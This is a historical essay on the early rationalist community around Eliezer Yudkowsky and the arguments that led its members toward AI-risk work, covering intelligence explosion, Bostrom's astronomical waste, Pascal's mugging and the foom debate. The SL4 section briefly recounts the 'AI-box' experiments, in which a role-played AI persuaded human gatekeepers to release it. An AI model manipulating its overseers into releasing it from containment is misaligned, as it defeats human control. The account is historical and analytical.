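# The early rationalist community around Eliezer Yudkowsky and its aim of saving the world

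## From the Extropians list to LessWrong: who the members were and where they met

The rationalist community is a loose network that formed, mostly online, around the American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its early members knew one another from mailing lists of the 1990s and early 2000s, and later from two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Many of them came to believe that machines smarter than humans would determine humanity's future, and that they should make that future go well. In 2000 Yudkowsky and two others founded a non-profit to build such a machine. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is based in Berkeley, California. Many early advocates of work on AI risk formed their goals among the people around it.

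Michael Vassar, the institute's president from 2009 to 2012, has pointed out that nobody used the phrase "rationalist community" in the early years. People called themselves transhumanists, Extropians or Singularitarians, and many belonged to several mailing lists at once.

### The Extropians

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, including ageing and death. The Extropians were transhumanists with strong libertarian leanings. Their founder, the philosopher Max More, grew up in England as Max O'Connor and moved to Los Angeles in 1987. The Observer (1995) ran a cover story on the movement and poked fun at the members' new names, among them Mark Plus and Simon! D Levy. More used "extropy" as the opposite of entropy, to mean order, vitality and the drive to improve. The magazine *Extropy* first appeared in 1988. More and Tom Bell later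 founded the Extropy Institute, which opened an email list in the early 1990s.

Almost nothing from the Extropians list's first years survives. Only paying members could read it, they weren't allowed to copy posts to outsiders, and nobody kept an archive. In *Re: Nextropians*, Yudkowsky (1999) was aghast to learn that five years of posts had vanished. Claims about who first raised a particular worry on the list before about 1996 therefore rest mostly on memory.

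In later discussions, members argued about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), copying minds into computers, nanotechnology (building things atom by atom), and how people might live without governments. In September 1998 they spent two weeks discussing what would happen once minds greater than human existed. Hal Finney, a programmer, had asked whether such minds would be as far beyond human understanding as human society is beyond an insect's. His message is among the fifteen in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998).

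According to *A double feature on the Extropians*, prominent members included the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Eric Drexler, who had made nanotechnology famous, as well as Yudkowsky and three others who matter for what came later:

- Robin Hanson is an economist at George Mason University. His homepage, *Robin D. Hanson*, also lists degrees in physics and philosophy and nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA.
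- Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who emailed and met other transhumanists in what little spare time his studies left him. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, as *The Misfit Prodigy* recounts.
- Wei Dai is a computer engineer whose 1998 proposal for digital cash, b-money, Bitcoin's inventor later cited.

Bostrom gave the group two of its standard terms, "superintelligence" and "existential risk." In a 1998 paper on how soon superintelligence might arrive, he defined it roughly as a mind much more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. In a 2002 paper, he described an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, though people had worried about extinction before the term existed.

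Max More wrote in a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress that most of current transhumanism grew from the Extropians. He has a stake in this claim, but the overlap in membership supports it, since Hanson, Bostrom, Dai and Yudkowsky all reappear on the later forums.

### Yudkowsky's first essays and the Singularitarians

Yudkowsky was born in September 1979 and attended neither high school nor college. He finished the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" at seventeen, on 18 November 1996, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which cites archived pages for most of its dates. The essay is about what happens to the pace of progress once the researchers are computers that keep getting faster. He wrote a technical sequel, "Coding a Transhuman AI", in 1998.

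The group took the term "the Singularity" from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. Vinge argued in a 1993 essay that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He compared this to a singularity because the old ways of predicting would fail beyond it. Writers have since used the term for several different things, including technological acceleration in general. In this group it meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change members expected to follow. Yudkowsky (1999) described it in *The Plan to Singularity* as "the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence".

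The group took both words and ideas from science fiction. Its members had grown up reading novels in which minds run on computers and people live for thousands of years, and they treated some of these ideas as engineering proposals. According to More, the novelist Charles Stross in turn credited years of reading the Extropians list for the ideas in his *Accelerando*.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, described the Extropians at their best as "extremely intelligent people throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock", but listed three recurring complaints: there was too little discussion of what to do now, nobody talking had the resources to do anything, and there were too many poor posts. He wanted less talk, so he started a new list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible. He approved each member himself, and the rules excluded discussion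 of philosophy, ethics and whether a given future was desirable. He sent anyone who wished to discuss those things back to the Extropians.

The list almost certainly launched on 11 April 1999. Timelines and the list's charter both give 11 March, but "March" is probably a slip. Yudkowsky's announcement, sent on 5 April, asked people not to post until the launch on 11 April. The charter also gives the day as a Sunday, and only the April date was a Sunday.

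That September, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked who had founded the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology non-profit, how they had incorporated and where their first money had come from. "I'm sure you can guess why I want to know," he added. On 1 January 2000 he published version 1.0 of *The Plan to Singularity*, which called for a "Singularity Institute", together with *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), a statement of what Singularitarians stood for.

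### SL4 and the shock levels

The first message on Yudkowsky's next list, SL4, went out on 6 February 2000. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates the list's creation to "around 2001", but the list's archive contains messages from the spring of 2000.

SL4 stands for "Shock Level 4", a level on a scale Yudkowsky drew up in 1999 that sorted people by how radical a future they could hear about without alarm.

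| Level | What a person at this level takes calmly | Whom Yudkowsky had in mind |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The technology of everyday life | The average person |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, living to a hundred | *Wired* readers, programmers, early adopters |
| SL2 | Medical immortality, travel between planets | The average science-fiction fan |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology, human-level AI, copying a mind into a computer | Extropians and other transhumanists |
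| SL4 | The Singularity, computers the size of planets, the end of life as we know it | Singularitarians |

Yudkowsky meant his future shock scale to measure what no longer fascinated people, but almost at once they began using it to report what still did. In *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, he explained in 2000 that someone at SL2 should be able to think about exploring the galaxy "without turning a hair". He put New Agers at around minus three because pyramids could still impress them. According to Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, you have probably found your own level if the ones below it seem boring and the ones above it seem flaky.

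The scale let a speaker judge how much an audience could take before it stopped listening. It also put its inventor's own small circle at the top. How calmly someone takes an idea is a poor guide to whether it is true, since a person can be calm about a technology that will never exist. The Foresight Institute said explicitly that it did not endorse any level as correct.

SL4 was for people who did not need the basics explained. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list as opposed to a "free speech" list and warned that moderators might step in. The Extropy Institute lent its server for that first live chat, and there was no quarrel with the parent list.

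The early traffic on the list was mixed. In March 2000 a member forwarded a *Washington Post* article about Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had warned that robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could bring "something like extinction" within two generations. Greg A (2000) replied in *Re: washington post article*, proposing to spread human social traits through "social automation" and recommending a commercial voicemail assistant as a working example. Two years later the list was the setting for Yudkowsky's "AI-box" experiments, in which he played an AI sealed off from the world and tried to persuade a volunteer gatekeeper to release it, using only typed conversation. Nathan Russell let it out in March 2002, and David McFadzean did the same in July.

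Several people who recur in this history wrote on SL4. Ben Goertzel was an AI researcher who had his own designs for a general-purpose thinking machine. Shane Legg, a New Zealander, had worked for one of Goertzel's companies. *The Future Is Extropian* (2025) mentions that he then worked at the AI start-up a2i2 with a former administrator of the Extropians list. In 2010 he co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind. Carl Shulman, who played the gatekeeper in a third AI-box experiment in August 2005, later did research for Yudkowsky's institute and for Bostrom's at Oxford. Vassar was on SL4 years before he became president. So were Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer who later moderated LessWrong, and Mitchell Porter, an Australian transhumanist who was still commenting on LessWrong long after most of the 1990s crowd had stopped posting.

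### The Singularity Institute

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins (then Sabine Stoeckel) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. Timelines gives the day, and the institute's first tax filing and Yudkowsky's note in *The Plan to Singularity* confirm the month. MIRI's history page gives the original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky concluded that such an AI would not be good by default, and the institute changed direction with him.

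Yudkowsky now wanted what he called Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose makers have designed its goals to be good for humanity and to stay that way. When the institute announced its charitable status in 2001, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, it described Friendly AI as "goal architectures for benevolence". It also mentioned "seed AI", meaning an AI that understands and rewrites its own design.

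The institute spent its first years near Atlanta and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Goertzel was its director of research from 2007 to 2010, and Vassar announced himself as president on 16 February 2009. Anna Salamon joined the staff in these years and later co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which taught the group's reasoning methods in workshops. The institute took its present name in January 2013.

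### Overcoming Bias

Yudkowsky became disappointed with SL4. According to LessWrong's history of the period, he kept telling the other members that they could not think straight, and he tried without success to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for how much new evidence should shift a probability.

His 2003 tutorial, "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning", opens with a medical problem. One per cent of women at a routine screening have breast cancer. The test detects 80 per cent of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. The reader has to work out how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer and 80 of them test positive, while about 950 of the 9,900 healthy women also test positive. The probability is therefore 80 out of 1,030, or a little under 8 per cent. Yudkowsky reported that most doctors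 guess 70 to 80 per cent.

Yudkowsky had little hope for people's judgement about superintelligence if they could go this wrong with the numbers in front of them. So after working on AI more or less alone for a while, he turned to teaching people how to reason. He had already mentioned a book on rationality in an SL4 message of April 2003, saying it might attract the "extremely bright programmers" his institute needed.

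The outlet was Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson started. LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* dates its first post, Hanson's "How To Join", to 20 November 2006. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford sponsored the site, which described its purpose as discussing how to be less biased. Anyone could comment, but the editors chose who posted. Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community* gives an early list of 21 contributors. It includes Bostrom, Finney, Shulman and Yudkowsky, along with academics such as the philosopher Michael Huemer and the economist Justin Wolfers, who had no part in the old mailing lists. Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the blog, according to Overcoming Bias' *About*.

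This subject was different from SL4's and had different origins. The word "bias" in the blog's name came from experimental psychology, above all from the work that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began around 1970. In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had taken part in student protests. Most people judged it more likely that Linda was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Yudkowsky told his readers about dozens of such findings.

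An older strand was General Semantics, a programme for clearer thinking that the Polish-American engineer Alfred Korzybski launched in 1933 with *Science and Sanity*. Korzybski's slogan was that the map is not the territory, meaning that people get into trouble when they confuse a description with what it describes. Science-fiction readers had known his ideas since the 1940s through A. E. van Vogt's *Null-A* novels. "Map and territory" became one of Yudkowsky's favourite figures of speech. He posted almost daily for long stretches, and his essays from these years on reasoning, science, ethics and AI became known as the Sequences.

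### LessWrong

By early 2009, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the two main writers of Overcoming Bias, wanted different things from the blog. *A Brief History of LessWrong* attributes the split to the blog's topics drifting too widely. Hanson kept Overcoming Bias as a personal blog, and Yudkowsky moved his essays to a new site, LessWrong, as its initial content.

LessWrong's domain name was registered on 10 December 2008. A test version went live on 26 February 2009, and reference works usually date the site to that month, but the editors did not open posting to ordinary users until 5 March. The software now let readers write their own posts, reply in threads and vote one another up or down, so an audience could turn into a community. For the first two months, Yudkowsky asked users to avoid his main subject, the Singularity and general AI, so that the new forum would settle on rationality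 first.

Wei Dai wrote on the Extropians list from 1997 to 2003, on SL4 from 2002 to 2008, and on LessWrong from 2009, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. From 1998 he also ran his own list, the everything-list, for people who took seriously the idea that all possible universes exist. In *everything-list and the Singularity* he told its members that he now spent most of his online discussion time at LessWrong. He thought they would like it there, because in his experience the ideas discussed in the two places very often attracted the same people.

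## Why saving the world seemed to follow from the argument

When Yudkowsky and his readers talked about saving the world, they meant it literally, and they believed that an argument had led them there. Put together from his essays, Bostrom's papers and the institute's own summaries, it runs like this:

1. An intelligence explosion is possible. An AI that is good enough at designing AIs could build a better one, which could build a better one still, and the result would soon be far more capable than people.
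2. The outcome will be either very good or fatal. A superintelligence could put an end to disease, ageing and poverty, or to humanity.
3. The stakes include everyone who might ever live, since extinction would also prevent all later generations.
4. Almost nobody is working on the problem.
5. So one more capable person can make an enormous difference.

The idea of an intelligence explosion is much older than the group. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credited it to the British statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993) compared the coming change to "the rise of human life on Earth".

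Yudkowsky decided to act on the idea of the Singularity almost as soon as he read about it. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled finding Vinge's paragraph about it in a library book. He first thought that Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

### The first version: hurry

A few months after that visit to the library, Yudkowsky published "Staring into the Singularity". He recommended it to "all humans on the planet Earth" in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), a message to the Extropians list, and announced its "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

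The essay opens with a calculation, which the Australian blogger Laurel Papworth (2005) reproduced in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Computing speed doubles every two years. If AIs as capable as human researchers take over the research, their speed doubles after two years, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the next in six months, then three months, and so on. The series 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … never exceeds 48 months, so in theory an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years. Yudkowsky put the date at 2021 and added that he would like to do it sooner.

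In this sum, thinking speed is the only limit on progress. But new chips also need factories, and many experiments can't be rushed, so real progress would fall behind the series long before the end. Yudkowsky later said that the Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's Law, the steady doubling the sum is based on.

One of Yudkowsky's two reasons to hurry was the number of people dying, which he put at 150,000 a day in *The Singularitarian Principles*. If a superintelligence would stop these deaths, anyone who brought it forward by an hour would save about 6,000 lives. He wrote that delay would condemn many people then living to death by old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he did not want them to die.

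The other reason was nanotechnology, which he expected to lead to a short war that could kill everyone. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky wanted AI to be built before nanotechnology, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He refused to campaign to slow nanotechnology down because he thought that a ban would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that politicians who had regulated one such technology would go on to regulate AI. He also wrote that his plan was the first attempt to sketch a complete path to the Singularity and had "no competition".

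This reasoning only works if a superintelligence would use its power well. The young Yudkowsky was sure that it would, because he thought any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover morality and then obey it. By 1997 he had what he thought was a proof, which he reconstructed, with visible pain, in his September 2008 essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*.

The argument begins with the premise that life either has a meaning or doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility has no effect on any calculation of expected value, and one may act as though life has a meaning. Philosophers have failed to find that meaning in 2,500 years, so the sensible thing is to build a mind that can. If that mind wiped out humanity, then either that was the right thing to do, or nothing is right or wrong and nobody has grounds to object.

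Let *p* be the chance that life has a meaning and *G* the gain from having a superintelligence find it and act on it. The expected gain from building one is *p* × *G* + (1 − *p*) × 0, which is positive however small *p* is. But the proof leaves out the possibility that human lives matter a great deal and the superintelligence has no interest in them. If that case has probability *q* and loss *L*, the expected gain becomes *p* × *G* − *q* × *L*, which may well be negative. In 2008, Yudkowsky attributed his error to having assumed, without noticing, that a logic which compels any mind to act is the same thing as what people mean by "right".

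By September 1998 Yudkowsky had stopped assuming that a moral superintelligence would spare people. He was still sure that the "Powers", Vinge's word for superhuman minds, would be ethical, but he thought they might take humans apart for spare atoms because it was efficient, and he was ready to accept that. He wrote that his dedication was "fairly unaffected" whether he put the probabilities of these outcomes at 0 or 90 per cent. He saw this as a strength because it let him weigh the arguments calmly, but it also meant that hardly any evidence of danger could have changed his plans.

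### The reversal of 2001–2003

MIRI (2024) attributes the institute's early change of direction to a mistaken "assumption that greater-than-human intelligence entails greater-than-human morality". Yudkowsky decided he had been "completely wrong" about this. The account is accurate but slightly simplified. The 1998 message shows that he had already stopped believing a moral machine would be safe for people, and had carried on anyway.

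The rest of the argument took several years to develop. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) treated benevolence as something that had to be designed into an AI. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, which he revised that April, he described his certainty that "superintelligent meant super-ethical" as a view he had held in the past, but added in brackets that this was "probably true". He still thought humanity's best chance of survival was to create the Singularity as fast as possible.

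Another of the 2008 essays, *My Naturalistic Awakening*, describes how Yudkowsky finally saw the mistake. He had begun to think of an AI as an "optimization process", meaning anything that steers events towards a narrow set of outcomes. Natural selection is one such process, and it produced the eye without wanting anything or considering whether eyes were good. A superintelligence would likewise steer towards whatever outcomes its design happened to pick out, and its skill at steering would not make those outcomes good.

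Yudkowsky argued that intelligence can serve almost any goal, an idea he later called the orthogonality thesis. A machine built to make paperclips could kill people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use. Yudkowsky challenged the economist Bryan Caplan to say which steps of the argument he denied. Caplan doubted the wider case but agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice".

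The last step was to act on the argument. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described realising that he had avoided changing his plans for six years and that he now had to stop and say "I'm not ready." Readers dated this realisation to late 2002.

Only the premise about the outcome had changed. Yudkowsky had thought that things would go well by default and that the main danger was delay. He now thought that they would go fatally wrong by default, and he worried about building a badly designed machine. He still saw a duty to act, but it now meant finishing the theory before building anything.

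If anything, the case for joining Yudkowsky became stronger. When any superintelligence was expected to be good, every AI laboratory was already helping, and a new recruit could only make it arrive slightly sooner. Once most designs looked fatal, the thousands of ordinary AI researchers no longer counted as help. Only a handful of people were working on a safe design, so each of them mattered more.

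One reader of the 2008 essay asked whether Yudkowsky had gone back far enough in rethinking his plans to reconsider whether AI was the best route at all. The reader quoted a December 2002 message in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see others try to enhance human intelligence, and offered his ideas to anyone who would put up at least a hundred million dollars a year. But he wrote that such projects were getting too little attention and that computers kept getting faster. The message may be older than his change of mind, so it doesn't settle the reader's question, but it does show that he had considered an alternative and rejected it for lack of money and time.

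People were also still dying at a rate of 150,000 a day. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address this argument, which had once moved Yudkowsky. Delay would cost lives, they write, "if it weren't for the fact that superintelligence kills exactly the same people". They recommend medical research, narrower AI tools and brain preservation instead. Their answer works if superintelligence is very likely to kill everyone, but an eighty-year-old who put the danger at 10 per cent could reasonably disagree.

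### Bostrom's sum

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) also argued for putting safety before speed, without relying on any view about the morality of machines. He began with suns that are "illuminating and heating empty rooms". An advanced civilisation could use that energy to support people, so every year of delay in settling space loses lives that people could have lived. He estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, in two ways. One estimate assumes that computers could run human minds, with each brain requiring 10¹⁷ operations per second and each star powering 10⁴². The other assumes ordinary biological people.

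| | Minds run on computers | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| People per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| People alive at one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives lost per second of delay, in the paper | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |
| The same, recalculated | 3 × 10²⁸ | 3 × 10¹³ |

This recalculation is based on a lifespan of a century, or about three billion seconds. Bostrom's figure for computer minds is about three times too high, and he later makes it "more than" 10²⁹. His biological figure is right. The error doesn't affect his argument, since he wanted to show only that the numbers are huge. He had already rejected a much larger estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković because it assumed that people could use energy in ways nobody yet knows.

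Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though, on these numbers, settling space one second sooner would add more than ten trillion lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. Suppose the usable future is a billion years long and equally valuable throughout. A delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of that value, while extinction would lose all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth as much as avoiding a delay of ten million years.

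The exact break-even point depends on how likely humanity already was to survive. A rise in the chance of survival from 99 to 100 per cent balances a delay of ten million years, while a rise from 50 to 51 per cent balances nearly twenty million, because a delay makes no difference if humanity dies out anyway. Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" reflects the low end. He concluded that, for utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

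If we count only biological people, a billion years at full capacity would include 10³⁰ lives, and one percentage point of that is 10²⁸. At today's rate, about 5 × 10¹⁴ people would die during a ten-million-year delay. That is more than ten trillion times fewer, so the deaths that had made Yudkowsky hurry make almost no difference to the calculation.

Many people will find this conclusion hard to accept, and whether they should accept it depends on their ethics. Bostrom assumed that future lives would be worth living, that each life counts in full no matter how many other people there are or how far in the future they live, and that it is good to create happy people as well as to help those who already exist. He thought the conclusion would still hold if some of these assumptions were only partly true, for instance if people gave somewhat less weight to later lives.

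Bostrom acknowledged that the argument is weaker without the last assumption. On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, we have obligations only to people who exist now or who will exist anyway, and people who never come to exist lose nothing. Extinction would then deprive six billion people of about forty years of life each. Bostrom put this in the same range as world poverty, hunger and disease, which makes preventing it very important but no reason to drop everything else.

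The stakes would once more be enormous if some people now alive could survive to enjoy the settled universe, and he thought it unreasonable to put the chance of that below about 1 per cent. But these people would have to live until the technology arrived, so speed would matter again, alongside safety, especially for older people such as Yudkowsky's grandparents.

The sum also depends on the danger coming to an end. If humanity faced a 1 per cent risk of extinction every century, it could expect to last only about 10,000 years, and removing that risk for one century would add only about a hundred years. Yudkowsky's answer was that a friendly superintelligence would guard against the other dangers too. In *The Plan to Singularity* he had defined the goal as a mind with "enough power to prevent catastrophe". That made AI a more attractive cause than, say, asteroids, but only for people who already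 accepted the intelligence explosion. Bostrom's paper is about existential risk in general and does not argue that AI is the largest one.

Bloggers of the period read Bostrom's paper. Peter (2007), in *Astronomical Waste*, a post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, took it to show that philanthropy should go mainly towards preventing extinction, on almost any ethical view that wasn't wholly selfish or very parochial. Bostrom had used "astronomical waste" to mean the loss caused by delay, but his message about safety eventually changed how people used the phrase. According to the encyclopedia entry *Astronomical waste*, people who cite the paper usually mean the loss caused by extinction.

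### Pascal's mugging

With 10³⁰ lives at stake, someone who improves the odds by one part in a trillion saves 10¹⁸ people on average. Almost any effort then seems worthwhile, however unlikely it is to work. Yudkowsky himself named this kind of problem in his October 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*.

A stranger asks for five dollars and says that if he doesn't get it, he will use magic powers from outside the universe to kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7.6 trillion threes. 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

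The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the calculation needs a specific probability. Solomonoff induction offers one formal way to assign it: each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis halves that hypothesis's probability. But a very short program can describe 3^^^^3. Adding a few symbols to the program lowers the probability slightly while enormously increasing the number of victims, so multiplying the two favors paying the stranger.

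Yudkowsky would not have paid the stranger, although a few months later he told his readers to "shut up and multiply". He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality, and he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution. His main worry was that, while a person would laugh at the stranger, an AI built to do the sum would act on the result.

One reader replied that paying might just as easily cause the deaths as prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With 3^^^^3 lives at stake, even the slightest imbalance is enough to favor paying.

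Hanson's suggestion, made in a comment, became known as the leverage penalty. If so many people exist, hardly any of them can be in a position to decide the fate of all the rest, so the chance that you are in that position should shrink as fast as the number of people grows. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that such a penalty could rule out hypotheses that are probable enough to act on. His own aim was at stake, because if 10³⁰ people are still to come, the penalty would apply to the claim that a few programmers alive today could decide their fate.

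In 2008 Phil Goetz, a regular commenter, said of the case for working on AI that Yudkowsky's readers were "entering into a Pascal's Wager situation". Nick Tarleton replied that Pascal had given no good reason to think his God more likely than one who rewards only unbelievers, whereas there were reasons to expect danger from AI. Carl Shulman pointed out that money could also reduce other risks of extinction, such as asteroid impacts. If the risk from AI were low enough, the same reasoning would favor working on those instead.

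Members did not think the risk was tiny. Another commenter cited a 2008 survey at an Oxford conference on global catastrophes, in which attendees put it at 5 per cent before 2100. People who attend such conferences may be unusually worried, but even a tenth of that figure is far higher than the odds that the stranger is telling the truth.

But the chance that one more donor or programmer will make the difference can be very small. In the philosophy paper *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub uses an argument from tiny chances to get a free pint. He needs no magic powers, only plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that any everyday act will affect it. A 2015 LessWrong post, *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, defends the common-sense reply that some probabilities are too small to care about, but concedes that any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary.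 If there is a cut-off, the argument for joining the group holds only for people whose chance of affecting the outcome is above it.

### Could one small project pull ahead of the world?

For a small team, that chance depends on how an intelligence explosion would unfold, and Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this. They debated it on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI published the posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is the imagined sound of an AI taking off.

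Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machine intelligence to transform the world, and Hanson thought the economy might eventually double in weeks or months. But he expected it to grow as a whole, with thousands of firms buying, copying and improving one another's work. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could go from unremarkable to overwhelmingly powerful in weeks or even hours, while everyone else made almost no progress. He had already pictured something like this in August 1999, when he told the Extropians that with the right program and one well-equipped nanotechnology laboratory, it would "be over before anyone has time to panic".

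If Hanson was right, a non-profit with a dozen staff would be one small participant among thousands. Any AI it built would have to coexist with everyone else's, and no single design would settle humanity's future. It would matter so much that the right dozen people did the work only if Yudkowsky was right that whoever wrote the first self-improving AI would choose the goals of the most powerful thing on Earth. A person could therefore accept everything about the intelligence explosion, the stakes and the neglect of the problem, but agree with Hanson on this point and have no special reason to join.

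Hanson argued from economic history. Farming and industry had each made the world economy grow many times faster, but neither had let one small group take over, because others copied what worked. He also asked his readers to imagine a company that makes tools, uses them to make better tools, and expects soon to own the world. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had planned something similar in 1962, when he wanted his team to use computers to become better at improving computers. His ideas spread widely, but they did not make his laboratory dominant.

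Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because the tools never improved the brains of the people who designed them. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he made the same point about the chip maker Intel. If its engineers had to use computers from 1998, they would slow down, but not to a 1998 rate of progress. If they got computers from 2018, ten years ahead of their time, chips would still not start doubling in speed every 1.8 months, because the engineers would have the same brains as before. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving the designer, and each gain would help to produce the next.

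Yudkowsky also thought that a few deep insights could matter more than a large store of accumulated knowledge. His example in *What I Think, If Not Why* was the Bayes net, a compact way of representing how many uncertain facts depend on one another. He pointed to evolution too, where human brains ended up three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's with much the same structure, yet only humans have built cities.

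Hanson did not accept that intelligence was a single thing a machine could improve. He was still unpersuaded in 2014, after reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The wiki article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes him as saying that "intelligence" just means an ability to do mental tasks, "averaged over many tasks". If so, a machine gets smarter by getting better at many separate things, and a small team is unlikely to make all those improvements by itself.

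Much of this depends on what Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), called the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Suppose an AI makes itself 10 per cent more capable and uses the gain to find a further improvement half as large, then one half as large as that, and so on. The gains add up to 20 per cent and the process dies out. If each gain instead leads to one at least as large, there is no such ceiling. Nobody in 2008 could measure the ratio. Hanson's evidence was a few episodes from history, all involving people who could copy one another, and Yudkowsky's was a comparison between two species. They held another debate, in person, in 2011, and neither conceded. In the 2013 paper, published when the institute was thirteen years old, Yudkowsky wrote that there had been very little attempt to treat Good's idea formally.

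Someone who agreed with Yudkowsky about all this could still doubt that his institute would be the project to pull ahead. Shane Legg raised this doubt in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He wrote that Yudkowsky's group was one small team among many, and that it had chosen a harder version of the problem and ruled out many of the available methods. He thought it would probably not be first, in which case "your work is unlikely to affect the future of humanity".

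Another reader answered, "Then we're all doomed." Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong regular, told Legg that there was no point in arriving sooner with a plan you didn't know to be safe. Yudkowsky said much the same, and added that he had already seen other AI researchers press ahead for fear that someone else would "take the prize". These are good reasons not to race, but they don't improve a slow team's chances of winning. A later commenter suggested that the institute could work out how to make an AI friendly, and whoever built the first powerful one could use the results. A small group could then matter without coming first. But Yudkowsky's reply to Legg had made this seem unlikely to work. He had written that "Do the right thing is not a module, it is the AI", and he did not believe that anyone could add friendliness to a finished machine.

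## Why the confident writing persuaded readers, and what critics said of it

Readers of Overcoming Bias and LessWrong found these arguments spread across hundreds of blog posts, and many came for posts on other subjects, such as probability, physics or the psychology of error. The posts were confident, personal and often funny. Someone who had enjoyed fifty of them was already inclined to trust Yudkowsky when they reached the ones about AI. People have argued since at least 2010 about whether he had earned that trust.

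### One essay from start to finish

Yudkowsky posted *Focus Your Uncertainty* on 5 August 2007. It takes a few minutes to read and doesn't mention AI. The main character is a television pundit who has to explain, after the event, why bond yields rose, fell or stayed the same. An experienced pundit can make any of the three outcomes fit a favourite theory, but this one is a novice who can't improvise. He has 100 minutes to prepare excuses for the next day's broadcast, and he must divide that time among the three outcomes.

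The pundit would rather not use probabilities. At school they were numbers printed next to a word problem, and nobody has given him any numbers. Splitting his time equally between the excuses would at least be easy to defend, and he imagines a review committee asking why he spent exactly 42 minutes on the third excuse rather than 41 or 43. But the Federal Reserve makes a major announcement tomorrow, so prices probably won't stay the same, and he doesn't want to spend 33 minutes on an excuse he won't need.

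He can divide his time by how strongly he expects each outcome, but not by plausibility, because all three are plausible. He notices that expectation is limited, as his minutes are, since any reason to expect "up" more is a reason to expect the others less. Yudkowsky ends by wishing for an art of squeezing as much anticipation as possible into the outcome that will actually happen, and asks what its rules would be. He never names the art, but by then the reader has worked out several of the rules and can identify it as probability theory.

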